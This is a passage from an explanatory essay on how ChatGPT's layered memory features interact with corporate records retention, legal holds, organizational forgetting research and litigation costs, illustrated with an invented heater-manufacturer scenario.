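# Persistent AI Memory and Deliberate Forgetting in Organizations

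## What AI memory adds to the records an organization keeps

Most large organizations have written rules for which information they keep and which they discard. AI memory is a newer store of information, made up of whatever an assistant application, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, keeps from past use and can bring into later conversations. Staff now draft, calculate and work through ideas in these applications, which keep a good deal of that material. Much of it would once have left no trace, and the existing rules were written for documents and email.

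### Records, schedules and lawsuits

A record is information an organization keeps as evidence of what it did or decided, such as a signed contract, a test report, or the minutes of a board meeting. The international standard for records management, ISO 15489-1, has a similar definition, which UN Archives reproduces in its glossary. Lawyers tend to use a broader one. The Sedona Conference (2020), an American legal institute that publishes guidance on electronic evidence, counts any information that has value to an organization as a record, whatever its format. The difference matters for chats with an assistant. A half-formed worry that an engineer types in a chat may well have value to the firm, but nobody typed it or kept it as evidence.

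A retention schedule lists how long an organization keeps each kind of record and what happens to it afterwards. The period can be a fixed length of time or depend on an event, such as six months after an audit in one of Sedona's examples. Disposal is the planned destruction or transfer (usually to an archive) of records whose period has ended. The ISO standard requires destruction to put a record "beyond any possible reconstruction", so a firm that deletes a document but keeps a good summary of it has arguably not met the requirement.

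Lawsuits interrupt scheduled disposal. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material to the other. To preserve that material, an organization issues a legal hold, an internal order to stop disposing of anything relevant to a current or expected dispute. A firm that shreds ten-year-old invoices every January, for example, must stop as soon as it expects a suit about those invoices. If it continues, it risks a finding of spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve.

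These rules only ever covered what somebody had recorded, on paper or on disk. Hallway conversations, meetings where nobody took minutes, and the wrong guesses an engineer made before finding the right answer left no record. Nobody decided to destroy any of this, and no schedule listed it. A court could question the people involved, but there was no document to hand over.

Some of this talk now produces text. An engineer who tries out a rough idea on an assistant leaves a written record of it, and meetings are starting to leave one too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for September 29, 2026 introduce a Meetings plugin, still in beta, that takes notes on what people say and saves a summary with action items. OpenAI deletes the audio once the notes are ready. Its recording feature for large customers works in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT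 record mode*, the audio is deleted immediately after transcription, while transcripts and summaries are kept for as long as the customer's retention policy allows. The law firm Pillsbury warns in *Stateful AI*, on its Internet and Technology Law blog, that employees may be adding to a growing organizational store without realizing it or knowing who can read it.

### What the model learned and what the application stores

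Telling an assistant something almost never changes the underlying AI model, as Loomba and Leong (2026) explain to clients of their law firm, ZwillGen, in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*. A language model consists of billions of numbers that its developer sets during training and that stay fixed while people chat with it. These numbers hold what the model learned in training. Separately, the application supplies the model with text for each reply, called the context, and may store information for later use. An assistant can seem to remember its user because the application keeps adding earlier information to the context. Without it, the model would process each message with no information from previous ones.

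Chats can still reach a model if the developer trains a later version on them. OpenAI may do this with chats from personal accounts when the relevant setting is on. It does not do so by default for business customers, according to OpenAI Academy's *Data governance and compliance* (2025).

Organizations mostly benefit when AI memory is kept as stored notes, because people can look up, correct and delete notes much as they would records in an ordinary database, whereas nobody can read one employee's remark out of a trained model or neatly remove it. Loomba and Leong conclude that the duties of access, correction, deletion and security that apply to a database of personal information may therefore apply to the notes too. For the same reason, the notes may also turn up in legal discovery.

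### Three layers in ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a convenient example because OpenAI added its layers of storage one at a time, and each works differently.

The chat log is the oldest of these records. It stores what the user typed and what the AI replied. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, an ordinary chat stays until the user deletes it or an employer's retention policy removes it. Archiving a chat hides it without deleting it.

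OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a small test of saved memories that February. The feature launched in April and reached business customers by September. A saved memory is a single fact about a user or project that ChatGPT stores apart from the chat log. If a user says once that they like meeting notes with the action items at the bottom, ChatGPT formats later notes that way. ChatGPT saved memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, typically a user typing "remember that...". It kept no link between a memory and the chat it came from, so deleting the chat did not delete the memory.

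Such a list misses most things, and its entries go stale. A note that someone is travelling to Singapore in July is still there in September. So in April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that reads through a user's past chats and works out what to carry forward. The same change introduced the third layer, the memory summary, which is an overview of the user that the system writes from many chats and keeps revising. Users don't have to ask for something to be included.

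Simon Willison's *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025) quotes long extracts from the summary ChatGPT had compiled about him, a software developer. One entry inferred that he was in Half Moon Bay, California, from his chats about local elections, restaurants and pelicans, and listed the months in which he had raised these subjects. Another rated 30 of his last 121 messages good and nine bad. Willison first noticed the drawbacks of the new memory when he asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume and the picture included a Half Moon Bay sign he had not requested. He acknowledged that the system had chosen details from his chats fairly well, but he objected to his lack of control over their use. He could read and prune the old list of saved memories, whereas the new summary went into every conversation without his say.

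The extracts come from one user, who prompted the model to print them, so they are weak evidence about the system as a whole. But they show the kind of information a background process can assemble from passing remarks.

The current version dates from June 4, 2026. Until then, OpenAI had used the background process to supplement saved memories because it was not good enough to stand alone. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a rebuilt system that can stand alone and needs about a fifth of the computing power to serve free users. It also rewrites entries as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Users can read and correct a high-level memory summary, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that it may leave out details the assistant can still use.

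Large employers got the rebuilt system three weeks after the first consumers did. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* for June 25, 2026, Enterprise administrators had about two weeks to try it before it turned on automatically in eligible accounts, unless they had opted out.

A single fact can therefore be copied several times. When a user types it, the application stores it in the chat log and, if there is a cue, also in the list of saved memories. Later the background process reads the log and may add the fact to its profile of the user. When the user starts a new chat, the application puts whatever looks relevant from these stores into the model's context. If the reply mentions the fact, the application stores it again in a new chat log with a new date. The sign in Willison's picture came from a fact that had gone through this whole process.

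Everything after the original log is a derived copy, meaning it is made from a stored item and can remain after that item is deleted. Search index entries are derived copies too. Pillsbury's lawyers note that raw chats and the material derived from them may follow different retention paths, and that deleting one does not automatically delete the other. Derived copies are also poor copies by records management standards. UN Archives lists integrity, or being complete and unaltered, among the qualities to look for in a record, while OpenAI designed the memory summary to leave things out and to change.

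### The heater firm

Suppose a firm with 2,000 staff makes space heaters and uses ChatGPT Enterprise. On March 10, 2026, one of its engineers asks the assistant for help with a test plan and mentions that the thermostat in a new model may overheat. In November, a customer burned by one of the heaters sues the firm, and the customer's lawyers want to know what the firm knew in March.

Whether the remark still exists depends first on how long the firm keeps its chats. By default it keeps them indefinitely, but an Enterprise owner can set a limit of 90 days or more. The table covers three settings, assuming the engineer deleted nothing and the firm let the rebuilt memory system switch on automatically in July.

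| How long the firm keeps chats | Chat log in November | Saved memory in November | Memory summary in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinitely | There in full, dated March 10 | There only if ChatGPT saved the remark in March | May well hold a version of the remark, and the system can reread the log |
| 180 days | Expired in early September | Same as above | May hold a version; the rebuilt system had about two months to read the log |
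| 90 days | Expired in early June | Same as above | Less likely; only the 2025 version of the process had a chance to read the log |

The setting barely affects the middle column because saved memories are stored separately, and OpenAI's published retention terms cover chats and files but not memories. The engineer never typed "remember this", so there is probably no saved memory, but it is hard to be sure because ChatGPT sometimes saves details without being asked.

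The right-hand column is the uncertain one, because how reliably deletion carries through to memory is a complicated technical question. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a piece of information to clear it from the memory summary as well as from the chats, which suggests that a summary can keep information after its source is deleted. If the 180-day row is right, the firm's retention policy has worked, but in November the only surviving trace of the remark may be a summary line recording that the engineer has worked on a thermostat that overheats. The engineer wrote only that it "may overheat". The date, the assistant's reply and the rest of the test plan are also gone.

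Memory could also create a newer copy of the remark. Suppose that in August the engineer asks ChatGPT for help with an email to the thermostat's supplier, and ChatGPT, drawing on memory, mentions the overheating. That exchange goes into a new log with its own 180-day retention period, so a remark the firm thought it was about to dispose of would stay on record into February 2027.

The engineer's chats could remain after the engineer left. Under OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*, an Enterprise customer that keeps chats indefinitely also keeps a former employee's chats indefinitely. But the engineer's colleagues may never have seen the warning. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* describes memories that belong to one account and cannot pass to anyone else, even inside the same firm. If Enterprise works the same way, the heater firm has up to 2,000 separate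 memories, and the one that mentioned the thermostat was no use to the person who signed off the product. Pillsbury's lawyers raise the possibility that what one employee types could affect how a system behaves for a different user weeks later. In that case, the engineer's chats might have affected what colleagues saw.

There are broadly four views on what should happen to a remark like the engineer's. The first is that the assistant should remember everything, because it becomes more useful the more it holds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has looked forward to systems that "get to know you over your life", as quoted in Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade*. The second, which underlies The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Defensible Disposition*, is that a firm should destroy records on a schedule, once no law, business need or legal hold requires them. The third is that the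 firm should have to keep the remark, because it may be the only proof of what the firm knew before the customer was hurt. The fourth is that people's pasts should be allowed to be forgotten, and that an engineer who was thinking aloud in March should not have to answer for it years later because an assistant recorded it.

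## The case for an assistant that remembers everything

People wanted complete records of their lives well before AI assistants existed. In 1998, Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft Research, set out to digitize as much of his life as he could, including photos, letters and memorabilia. In *Total Recall*, Bell and Gemmell (2009) drew on that project to argue that anyone would soon be able to record a whole life in fine detail at little cost. Gemmell and Bell opened their talk, also titled *Total Recall*, by asking "What if you never had to forget anything?" They promised gains in health, learning and productivity from capturing everything a person sees and hears, and even each heartbeat.

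The main reason to keep everything, even though most of it is dull, is that nobody can tell in advance which parts will matter. The heater firm's engineer mentioned the thermostat in a chat about something else, and anyone sorting the firm's chats that week would probably have deleted the remark.

The authors expected worries about privacy, and Bell answered that the archive belonged to the person it recorded. In an interview with Microsoft (2009), he called it "a memory aid and a record aid" for personal use and distinguished his life-logging from putting a life on Facebook. Asked why anyone would spend time recording a life instead of living it, he told the reporter Boran, "In the end, you have immortality."

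Archivists were less enthusiastic about it. The book promises that the reader will "become the librarian, archivist, cartographer, and curator of your life", but a review, also titled *Total Recall* (2010), complained that neither author showed any sign of having talked to a librarian, archivist or curator. The complaint is fair, since much of an archivist's job is deciding what not to keep. SIGCIS's *Total Recall and e-memory Revolution are coming*, a report on a 2009 talk by the two men, accepted that the change might be inevitable but said privacy, security and technical problems could delay it longer than most people expected.

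### Altman's version

Bell had to search his archive himself, but a language model can read an archive and bring up the relevant part unprompted. Sam Altman's case for memory is based on this ability. In the transcript of a live interview, Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'* (2025), he describes his ideal as a very small reasoning model with "a trillion tokens of context" that holds every conversation, book and email of a person's life. He adds that "your company just does the same thing for all your company's data." He says OpenAI can't build this yet and that he sees every other approach as a compromise.

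A token is a chunk of text, roughly three-quarters of an English word, so the trillion tokens in Altman's ideal would hold about 750 billion words. Someone who read, heard and spoke 100,000 words a day for 80 years would get through only about three billion. At the same daily rate, the heater firm's 2,000 staff would get through 50 billion words in a working year, so a trillion tokens would last them 15 years. Altman's ideal therefore suits a mid-sized company much better than one person.

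The model in this design never retrains, so the archive would stay outside it, as ChatGPT's stored memories do now.

Altman told a podcast host in December 2025 that even the world's best personal assistant can't remember every word a client has ever said, but that AI will. *Seven Big Thoughts on OpenAI's Strategy & Future* (Kantrowitz, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that recalls the decisions a user has brought to it, looks at how they turned out, and advises on the next one accordingly. Memory also lets users ask shorter questions. Altman said on another podcast, quoted by Barchart, that he can now ask a question in a few words because ChatGPT knows enough about the rest of his life to work out what he wants.

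By August 2026 he was describing something close to Bell's recorder. IANS's *Next‑gen ChatGPT to constantly watch users' screens, meetings for context-sensitive assistance* (2026) reports his plan for an assistant that "watches every meeting you're in, records every call", which OpenAI might unveil within six months. He gave the example of a startup head with too much going on for one person to track. As this person types a sales email, the assistant would use the customer's history and past conversations to suggest changes, and might point out a mistake. Users would choose which sources to connect, and the assistant would not make decisions for them.

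OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, makes a similar point about business in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, saying that what matters with a hard task at work is whether the AI can do it and has all the context. Much of the context for the heater firm's work is in old emails, chats and people's heads. A new hire spends months picking it up, and an assistant with no memory has to get it from the user again in every chat.

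OpenAI would profit from memory even if the gains to users were modest. Kantrowitz points out that a user who has spent years teaching one assistant about their life would find it very hard to leave, and reports that Altman expects people to invest in an assistant and then stay. This incentive is a reason to want figures on how much users benefit, though it doesn't make the argument for memory wrong.

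### What OpenAI measured

When OpenAI released its rebuilt memory system in June 2026, it published scores comparing it with the 2024 saved memories and the 2025 mix of saved memories and background processing. The comparison used the versions that paying subscribers had. The scores below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*.

In one test of carrying context forward, the model gets a question it can answer well only if it recalls a fact about the user, and it passes if it uses that fact correctly. In OpenAI's example, a diver asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT offers a general shopping list and leaves the diver to check what fits. With memory, it names the diver's camera, housing and flashes and recommends a particular trigger. The pass rate was 41.5% for the 2024 version, 67.9% for 2025 and 82.8% for 2026.

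Another test measures whether ChatGPT follows a user's preferences and constraints, for instance by suggesting meat-free meals when a vegetarian asks for meal ideas for the week. ChatGPT's score rose from 31.4% to 71.3%.

The last measures whether memory stays current. The right answer changes over time, as when a user who was in Singapore last month asks for takeout tonight. The score was 52.2% in 2025 and 75.1% in 2026. AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* plausibly attributes the original system's trouble with this to giving recent facts little extra weight, so it could recall a former employer's name instead of the current one.

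These are large improvements in two years. On the context test, the failure rate fell from 58.5% to 17.2%. But OpenAI wrote and scored the tests, and its examples are about cameras and holidays, where a wrong answer does little harm. The tests also mostly reward using a memory when one is needed. They cover instructions such as not to mention a certain person again, but they would probably not penalize a system for adding an unrequested Half Moon Bay sign to a picture of a dog. The system also still fails about one question in six on the context test, which is a lot if the question is whether anyone ever raised a concern about a thermostat.

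### What organizations forget

Older evidence for the value of memory in companies comes from research on organizational forgetting, the loss of know-how that a firm once had. This research grew out of the study of learning curves. Factories get faster with practice, and economists long measured practice by the total number of units a factory had ever built. That total can only rise, so by this measure a factory that shut for a year should pick up exactly where it left off.

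In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple tested this on the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessel of the Second World War. They replaced the running total with a stock of knowledge that could shrink:

Kₜ = λKₜ₋₁ + qₜ

K is the yard's know-how in month t, q is the number of ships it built that month, and λ (lambda) is the share of know-how that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, no know-how is lost and the formula gives the old running total. The researchers estimated λ from the production data. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a newsletter essay that relays a later summary of the work, gives their estimate of the loss as 15% to 25% a month. At those rates, a yard that stood idle for a year would keep between 3% and 14% of its know-how.

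Estimated rates of knowledge loss varied widely in other industries. In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple followed 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, owned by 10 franchisees, week by week for a year and a half. The cost of making a pizza fell as stores gained experience, but only about 47% of the knowledge they had at the start of a month remained at the end. By that estimate, a store that stopped making pizzas would have about a tenth of its know-how left after three months.

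In 2000, Lanier Benkard studied Lockheed's records for the L-1011, a wide-body airliner. When orders dropped and production slowed, each plane began to take more labor, which a simple learning curve can't explain. He estimated that the firm kept 61% of its experience over a year, a loss of about 4% a month. Part of the extra labor also came from switching to a new version of the plane, because only some of the old experience carried over.

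The shipyard result has held up less well. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from primary sources at the National Archives, which let him account for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to a different ship will look slower even if nobody has forgotten anything. His estimates of forgetting were "much smaller than previously reported, and may well be zero." The newsletter essay gives his rate as 3% to 6% a month and concludes that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true at 6%, but at 3% it would take nearly two years, and Thompson's own wording is more cautious than either figure. He could make the correction only because somebody had kept the yards' records for sixty years, which is a small point in favor of keeping records.

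It's also unclear that know-how leaves when workers do. Argote and her colleagues included hiring and firing in their shipyard model, and neither explained much of the loss. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem?* describes a study by economists of costs before and after strikes by workers building two airliners, the MD-80 and the L-1011. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. The economists attributed this to supervisors and managers, who took the strikers' places on the line and still knew how to build the planes.

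Organizations in some industries forget, and estimates of the rate range from no loss to half the stock of knowledge each month. A firm deciding whether to pay for AI memory should not assume the 1990 shipyard estimate applies to it, although that estimate is the best known.

### Which losses memory would cure

Organizations sometimes lose know-how on purpose. In 2004, the management scholars Pablo Martin de Holan and Nelson Phillips, who studied hotels in Cuba that foreign companies ran with local partners, distinguished accidental forgetting from deliberate forgetting. They also distinguished long-established knowledge from newly acquired knowledge. The table applies these distinctions to the heater firm, with invented examples.

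| Kind of forgetting | Example at the heater firm | What AI memory would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental, established knowledge | The firm pauses a product for a year, and nobody recalls why one safety test runs for nine hours | Help, if somebody once explained the reason to the assistant |
| Accidental, new knowledge | The engineer's worry about the thermostat never gets beyond one chat | Help a good deal, if colleagues' assistants can find it |
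| Deliberate, established knowledge | The firm changes suppliers and retires its old assembly instructions | Hurt, if the assistant keeps suggesting the old instructions |
| Deliberate, new knowledge | The firm tries a cheaper fuse, which fails, and drops the idea | Help if it kept the reason for the decision, hurt if it kept only the idea |

An assistant that remembers everything treats all four cases alike, including those in the bottom two rows, where the firm wanted to forget. Supporters of such an assistant can reasonably reply that a good memory tracks changes, so the assistant would recognize that the old instructions were out of date. OpenAI's test of staying current checks for something like this, and a score of 75.1% suggests that the reply is right most of the time.

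Even in the top two rows, an assistant can recall only what passed through it. Most of what a welder or a pizza cook knows is manual skill, and few of them type it up. AI memory suits office work better because engineers, lawyers and salespeople now do much of their reasoning in text. The best-measured cases of forgetting therefore come from work where AI memory would help least.

Figures from office work tend to come from the companies selling the tools. According to Glasp, Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, reported that its agents completed roughly six times as many tasks in tests once they could carry workarounds from one session to the next. This is the second row of the table, applied to software instead of staff. Without memory, an agent that finds a way around a quirk in a document system has to find it again in the next session. But a sixfold rise could mean going from 2% to 12%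 of tasks or from 15% to 90%, and the difference would matter a great deal to a law firm.

### Storage, retrieval and access

The view depends on storage being cheap, and for text it clearly is. The heater firm's 50 billion words a year would fill about 300 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Video of every meeting would need far more. Processing is the larger expense, and OpenAI had to reduce it before it could offer the rebuilt system to free users. A firm with a large store also has to pay lawyers to read it in a lawsuit.

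The case also assumes that retrieval is good, which is less certain. Suppose a task draws on three remembered facts and the assistant gets each one right 82.8% of the time, independently of the others. It would get all three right only 57% of the time. Scores have risen since 2024 and may keep rising, but a firm can't rely on improvements that haven't happened yet. Remembering also makes some answers worse.

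Controlling access is the hardest of the three at work. Bell kept his archive to himself. Altman wants one service that follows people across their lives and into other companies' apps, and that knows "what to share and what not to share", as he put it in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*. One person can mostly handle this by choosing which accounts to connect. In a company, the thermostat warning helps only if it reaches the person who signs off the product, so some memory has to pass between employees. But the engineer's chats may also hold a complaint about a manager, a question about a medical appointment and a draft letter to another employer.

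Somebody has to decide which of these can be shared, for 2,000 people, and update those decisions as staff change jobs. Barchart warns that a thief with access to one person's account could use it as a search engine for damaging information about that person. A memory shared across the firm would expose everyone in it to the same kind of search, and the thief could be an insider.

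## The case for destroying records on a schedule

Records managers assume that an organization should destroy most of what it creates and needs a reason to keep the rest. Under the principles of ARMA International, their professional association, an organization "shall provide secure and appropriate disposition" for records that neither the law nor its own policies require it to keep. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Information Governance, Second Edition* (2018) quotes that rule approvingly and calls disposal a core part of managing information.

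Disposal is sometimes a legal duty as well. American websites that collect personal information from children must delete it once they no longer reasonably need it, and European data protection law goes further. In 2005 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, brought a complaint against the retail chain BJ's Wholesale Club. The Sedona Conference's *The Sedona Guidelines* (2007) recounts the agency's allegation that BJ's had put customers at unnecessary risk by storing their personal information for up to 30 days without a business need.

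Most employees feel no such duty. In a 2012 study by the consultancy Cohasset Associates, more than 90% of respondents said parts of their company had a "fear" of deleting information, according to ASIS's *Don't Overdo Data Retention* (2013). The fear has some basis, since a firm that deletes the wrong document can lose a lawsuit over it. Keeping a file rarely gets anyone into trouble in the short term.

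In *Why Destruction of Information Is So Difficult and So Essential* (2018), Randolph Kahn, a lawyer who helps companies clear out old data, describes how they accumulated so much of it. When records were on paper, employees boxed up their files once a year and applied one retention rule to each box. Nobody can apply rules file by file to millions of emails. Lawyers made the problem worse by issuing legal holds much broader than the dispute required, which stopped disposal that was already due. Then analytics software gave managers a reason to want old data, since they might learn something by querying it. That reasoning was an early version of the argument for an assistant that remembers everything.

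### When to destroy something

In 2019 The Sedona Conference set out three principles for disposal:

1. An organization may dispose of its information unless it has a legal duty to retain or preserve it.
2. An organization planning its disposal should identify and manage the risks of keeping too much.
3. Disposal should follow policies that fit the organization's information, its technology and its objectives.

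The opening principle uses the word "may", so disposal outside the special cases above is a professional duty that the law permits but seldom requires.

Sedona also advises organizations to dispose of information once no legal or business requirement applies and the cost and risk of keeping it outweigh its value. That value includes everyday use, audits, contracts, and possible usefulness in a lawsuit that nobody yet expects. Keeping the information means paying to store and search it, paying lawyers to read it, and risking harm if someone steals it.

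Information usually loses value as it ages, while the cost and risk of keeping it rise. An email about a meeting room may be worthless once its recipient has read it. An employee's contact details are useful as long as the person stays, which Sedona notes could be two weeks or 40 years. It never makes sense to destroy a company's founding documents.

The test is sensible, but nobody can do the calculation for each file. The costs depend mostly on lawsuits and thefts that may never happen, and the value depends on questions nobody has asked yet. With a retention schedule, an organization makes the judgment once for each kind of record and applies it to every record of that kind.

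### Making a schedule

The work starts with an inventory of what the organization holds and where. The heater firm's inventory would cover its servers, shared drives, phones and backups, and any copies held by its law firm, suppliers and the companies that host its software. Firms often get this wrong. In a 2006 New York case, *Phoenix Four*, a technician on a routine repair call found relevant files on a server where the defendant had not known there were any. The specialist who understood the system had left. The court penalized the defendant's lawyers for relying on their client's word about where its data was.

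Next, the firm sorts what it found into classes. Narrow classes allow more precise rules than broad ones, so the firm keeps less useless material, but employees are less likely to apply them correctly. Without classes, a firm can safely destroy a record only when it is older than the longest retention period for anything the firm holds, so it would have to keep invoices as long as safety tests.

For each class of records, the firm looks up the legal minimum in every place where it does business. American health privacy rules, for instance, set a six-year period for certain documents, and tax law requires companies to keep enough paperwork to support the expenses they deduct. The firm then finds out how long the departments that use each class need it, preferably by checking how often anyone opens the old files. The retention period has to satisfy both the legal minimum and the business need.

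The period also needs a trigger, the date or event from which it is counted. The table shows part of a schedule for the heater firm. The periods are invented, and a real firm would check its own with its lawyers.

| Class | What starts the clock | Why the firm keeps it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier invoices | The tax year ends | Tax law | 7 years |
| Staff files | The employee leaves | Employment law and possible claims by former staff | 6 years |
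| Design and safety tests | The firm sells its last heater of that model | Product improvement and injury claims | 15 years |
| Safety complaints | The firm sells its last heater of that model | The same | 15 years |
| Routine email | The email arrives | No lasting reason | 60 days, unless someone files it as a record |

The email rule follows an example from Sedona, in which a company deletes email from its server after 60 days but lets staff move anything that matters. Such rules fail if staff work around them. Sedona describes IT departments that limit mailbox size to reduce the load on the system, which leads employees to save old email on their own laptops, where it is less secure and harder to find in a lawsuit.

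An organization can carry out a legal hold by stopping all deletion, stopping it only for the employees involved, or copying the relevant material somewhere safe and letting deletion continue. Stopping all deletion is easy at first but becomes a burden later, especially for a large company whose lawsuits overlap so that one hold runs into the next. When the dispute ends, the firm has to release the hold and return the material to its normal schedule, which is easy to forget because nobody outside the firm is asking for it.

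The last step is the destruction itself, which the firm should document. American law does not generally require this, but a log of what the firm destroyed, when and under which rule helps it show a court that it followed its ordinary practice. Copies held by others must be destroyed too. Sedona advises firms to write disposal terms into their contracts with cloud providers and to check that a provider hasn't kept material the firm has destroyed.

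An AI assistant fits this procedure only in part. Each chat has a date, so a firm can set a retention period for its chat logs, much as it does for email. A memory summary has no obvious trigger, because the system keeps rewriting it. A line about the thermostat might come from March, but the summary that contains it could be a day old. Sedona advises a firm to ask, before adopting any new application, whether the application can dispose of information automatically, whether anyone could recover that information afterwards, and how the firm would preserve it under a legal hold. For ChatGPT, the heater firm can answer the first question for chat logs but not for saved memories.

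### What keeping too much costs

Storage is the weakest of the cost arguments. *Defensible Data Deletion* (2014), a law journal article, cites an estimate of almost $5 million a year to store a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, including equipment and staff. Kahn gave a range of $5 million to $10 million in 2018. At these prices, the heater firm's 300 gigabytes of text would cost only $1,500 to $3,000 a year to keep. Storage becomes a serious expense for companies that hold petabytes of video, images and duplicate files.

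Cheap storage doesn't oblige a company to keep its records. In a 2010 Florida case, *Managed Care Solutions v. Essent Healthcare*, the judge rejected one side's argument that no reasonable business would need to destroy its data after 13 months when it could store the data so inexpensively.

Reading the material in a lawsuit costs far more. *Where the Money Goes* (2012), by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of the research institute RAND, examined what companies spent to produce electronic documents for the other side. It drew on figures from 57 lawsuits and regulatory investigations at eight very large companies, and on interviews with their legal staff. Having people review the documents typically took about 73% of the money, processing them (mainly using software to reduce the volume) took 19%, and collecting them took 8%. Around 70% of all spending went to outside law firms.

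RAND warned that neither the companies nor the cases were a representative sample. Each company picked at least five of its own cases, and three of the eight companies made drugs, medical devices or similar products. The percentages may not hold for a firm of 2,000 people. Review is still unlikely to be cheap anywhere, because a person has to look at each document and decide whether it is relevant and whether it is confidential legal advice.

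The fastest review rate RAND found claimed for people working without special software was about 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. A trained speed reader could read about a page and a half in that time and understand half of it. Vendors of software that groups similar documents claimed 200 to 500 an hour, which RAND doubted for most large cases. *Defensible Data Deletion* calls even 100 an hour "very aggressive" and calculates that 500 million items would take five million hours at that rate, which is a year's work for 2,500 lawyers.

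Suppose the heater firm has to review a million documents. One lawyer reading 100 an hour would need 10,000 hours, or five years. If half the documents were already past their retention periods, destroying them on schedule would have saved 5,000 hours. At 50 documents an hour, it would have saved 10,000 hours.

The one-half figure is only an assumption, and the real saving depends on which documents a lawsuit concerns. A dispute about a heater that went on sale last year will involve few ten-year-old files. The firm also pays for the schedule every year, even if nobody sues it, and AI tools can now do much of the reading for less. Disposal pays best for large companies that are constantly in court, like those RAND studied.

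Advocates of disposal often cite a study by DuPont, the chemical company, of documents it had kept past their retention periods and then paid lawyers to review. The study traces back to DuPont's legal department, whose records manager, Linda Davis, co-taught a session for corporate lawyers, Davis and Tucker's *Records Retention* (2008). But people usually repeat the figures without explaining how DuPont counted the documents or the costs, so they are closer to anecdote than measurement.

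*Preservation Costs Survey Final Report* (Hubbard, 2014) provides better evidence. It surveyed companies about what they spend on preserving material for lawsuits. On average, they collected and reviewed slightly less than half of what they preserved, and used still less in court. Cutting the time employees spend on legal holds by 3% would save each of the largest companies over $1 million a year, which implies that this time cost each of them more than $33 million a year. The companies estimated their own costs and had reason to want lighter rules, but the costs would be large even if they exaggerated somewhat.

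Few of the pages that parties produce in litigation matter at trial. KMWorld's *The High Cost of the Litigation Process* cites a study of large American cases that went to trial in 2008, in which the parties produced about five million pages on average and marked about 5,000, or one in a thousand, as exhibits. A retention schedule could not have destroyed only the unused pages, because it sorts records by class and age, and the page that decides a case may be as old as the rest.

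Keeping old records also makes a data breach more expensive. Sedona cites a 2018 study by the Ponemon Institute, which researches data security, that put the average cost of a breach at roughly $4 million, or $148 for each lost or stolen record. Health and finance companies paid well above that average. The two averages imply a typical breach of about 27,000 records. If the heater firm lost that many customer records and half belonged to people whose warranties had lapsed years ago, those old records would account for about $2 million of the cost.

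Those figures are eight years old, and costs don't rise in strict proportion to the number of records. A company must find the break-in and repair its systems even if the thief took only one file. But the number of people it has to notify, and who might sue, depends on how many records it kept. This argument for disposal is stronger than the one about lawyers' time, because it applies even to firms that never go to court, and better document review doesn't weaken it.

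### Arthur Andersen and the limits on shredding

In the best-known case of document destruction, Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, said it was following its own policy. Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in late 2001 after years of misleading accounts. That October, as the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, began looking into Enron, Andersen managers reminded staff to comply with the firm's document policy. Staff then destroyed large quantities of Enron paperwork and continued until the regulator's subpoena arrived in November. A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction of justice in 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that summer.

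In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction. In a passage corporate lawyers have quoted since, the justices observed that retention policies are common in business and exist partly "to keep certain information from getting into the hands of others", including the government. They added that a manager does nothing wrong by telling employees to follow a valid policy in ordinary circumstances.

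The ruling was narrower than the quotations suggest. The Court found that the jury instructions had not required enough proof of guilt. It did not decide whether Andersen's staff had a particular official proceeding in mind when they shredded documents, and, as The Sedona Conference points out, it did not endorse the shredding.

By then Congress had changed the law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, its response to Enron and other accounting scandals, made it a crime to knowingly destroy records with intent to obstruct a federal investigation. The offense also covers destruction in "contemplation" of an investigation that has not begun. Another provision covers anyone who corruptly destroys a record to keep it out of an official proceeding. Each carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors therefore no longer needed the older law under which Andersen won its appeal. When the government asked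 the Supreme Court not to hear that appeal, it predicted that prosecutors would mostly use the new law for document destruction.

### The duty to preserve

Criminal cases are rare, and the main day-to-day limit on destroying records is the duty to preserve relevant material, which begins when someone sues an organization or it should reasonably expect a lawsuit.

The duty to preserve records does not cover everything. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a much-cited 2003 decision, a New York judge held that a company facing a lawsuit clearly need not keep "every shred of paper" and every email, because such a rule would cripple large companies that are almost always in litigation. In *In re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation*, a 1982 decision about the herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, Dow, one of the manufacturers, wanted to resume its scheduled disposal of records. The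 court saw no reason to make Dow store "millions of pieces of paper" unrelated to the case, and allowed the disposal after giving the plaintiffs 90 days to inspect and copy the documents.

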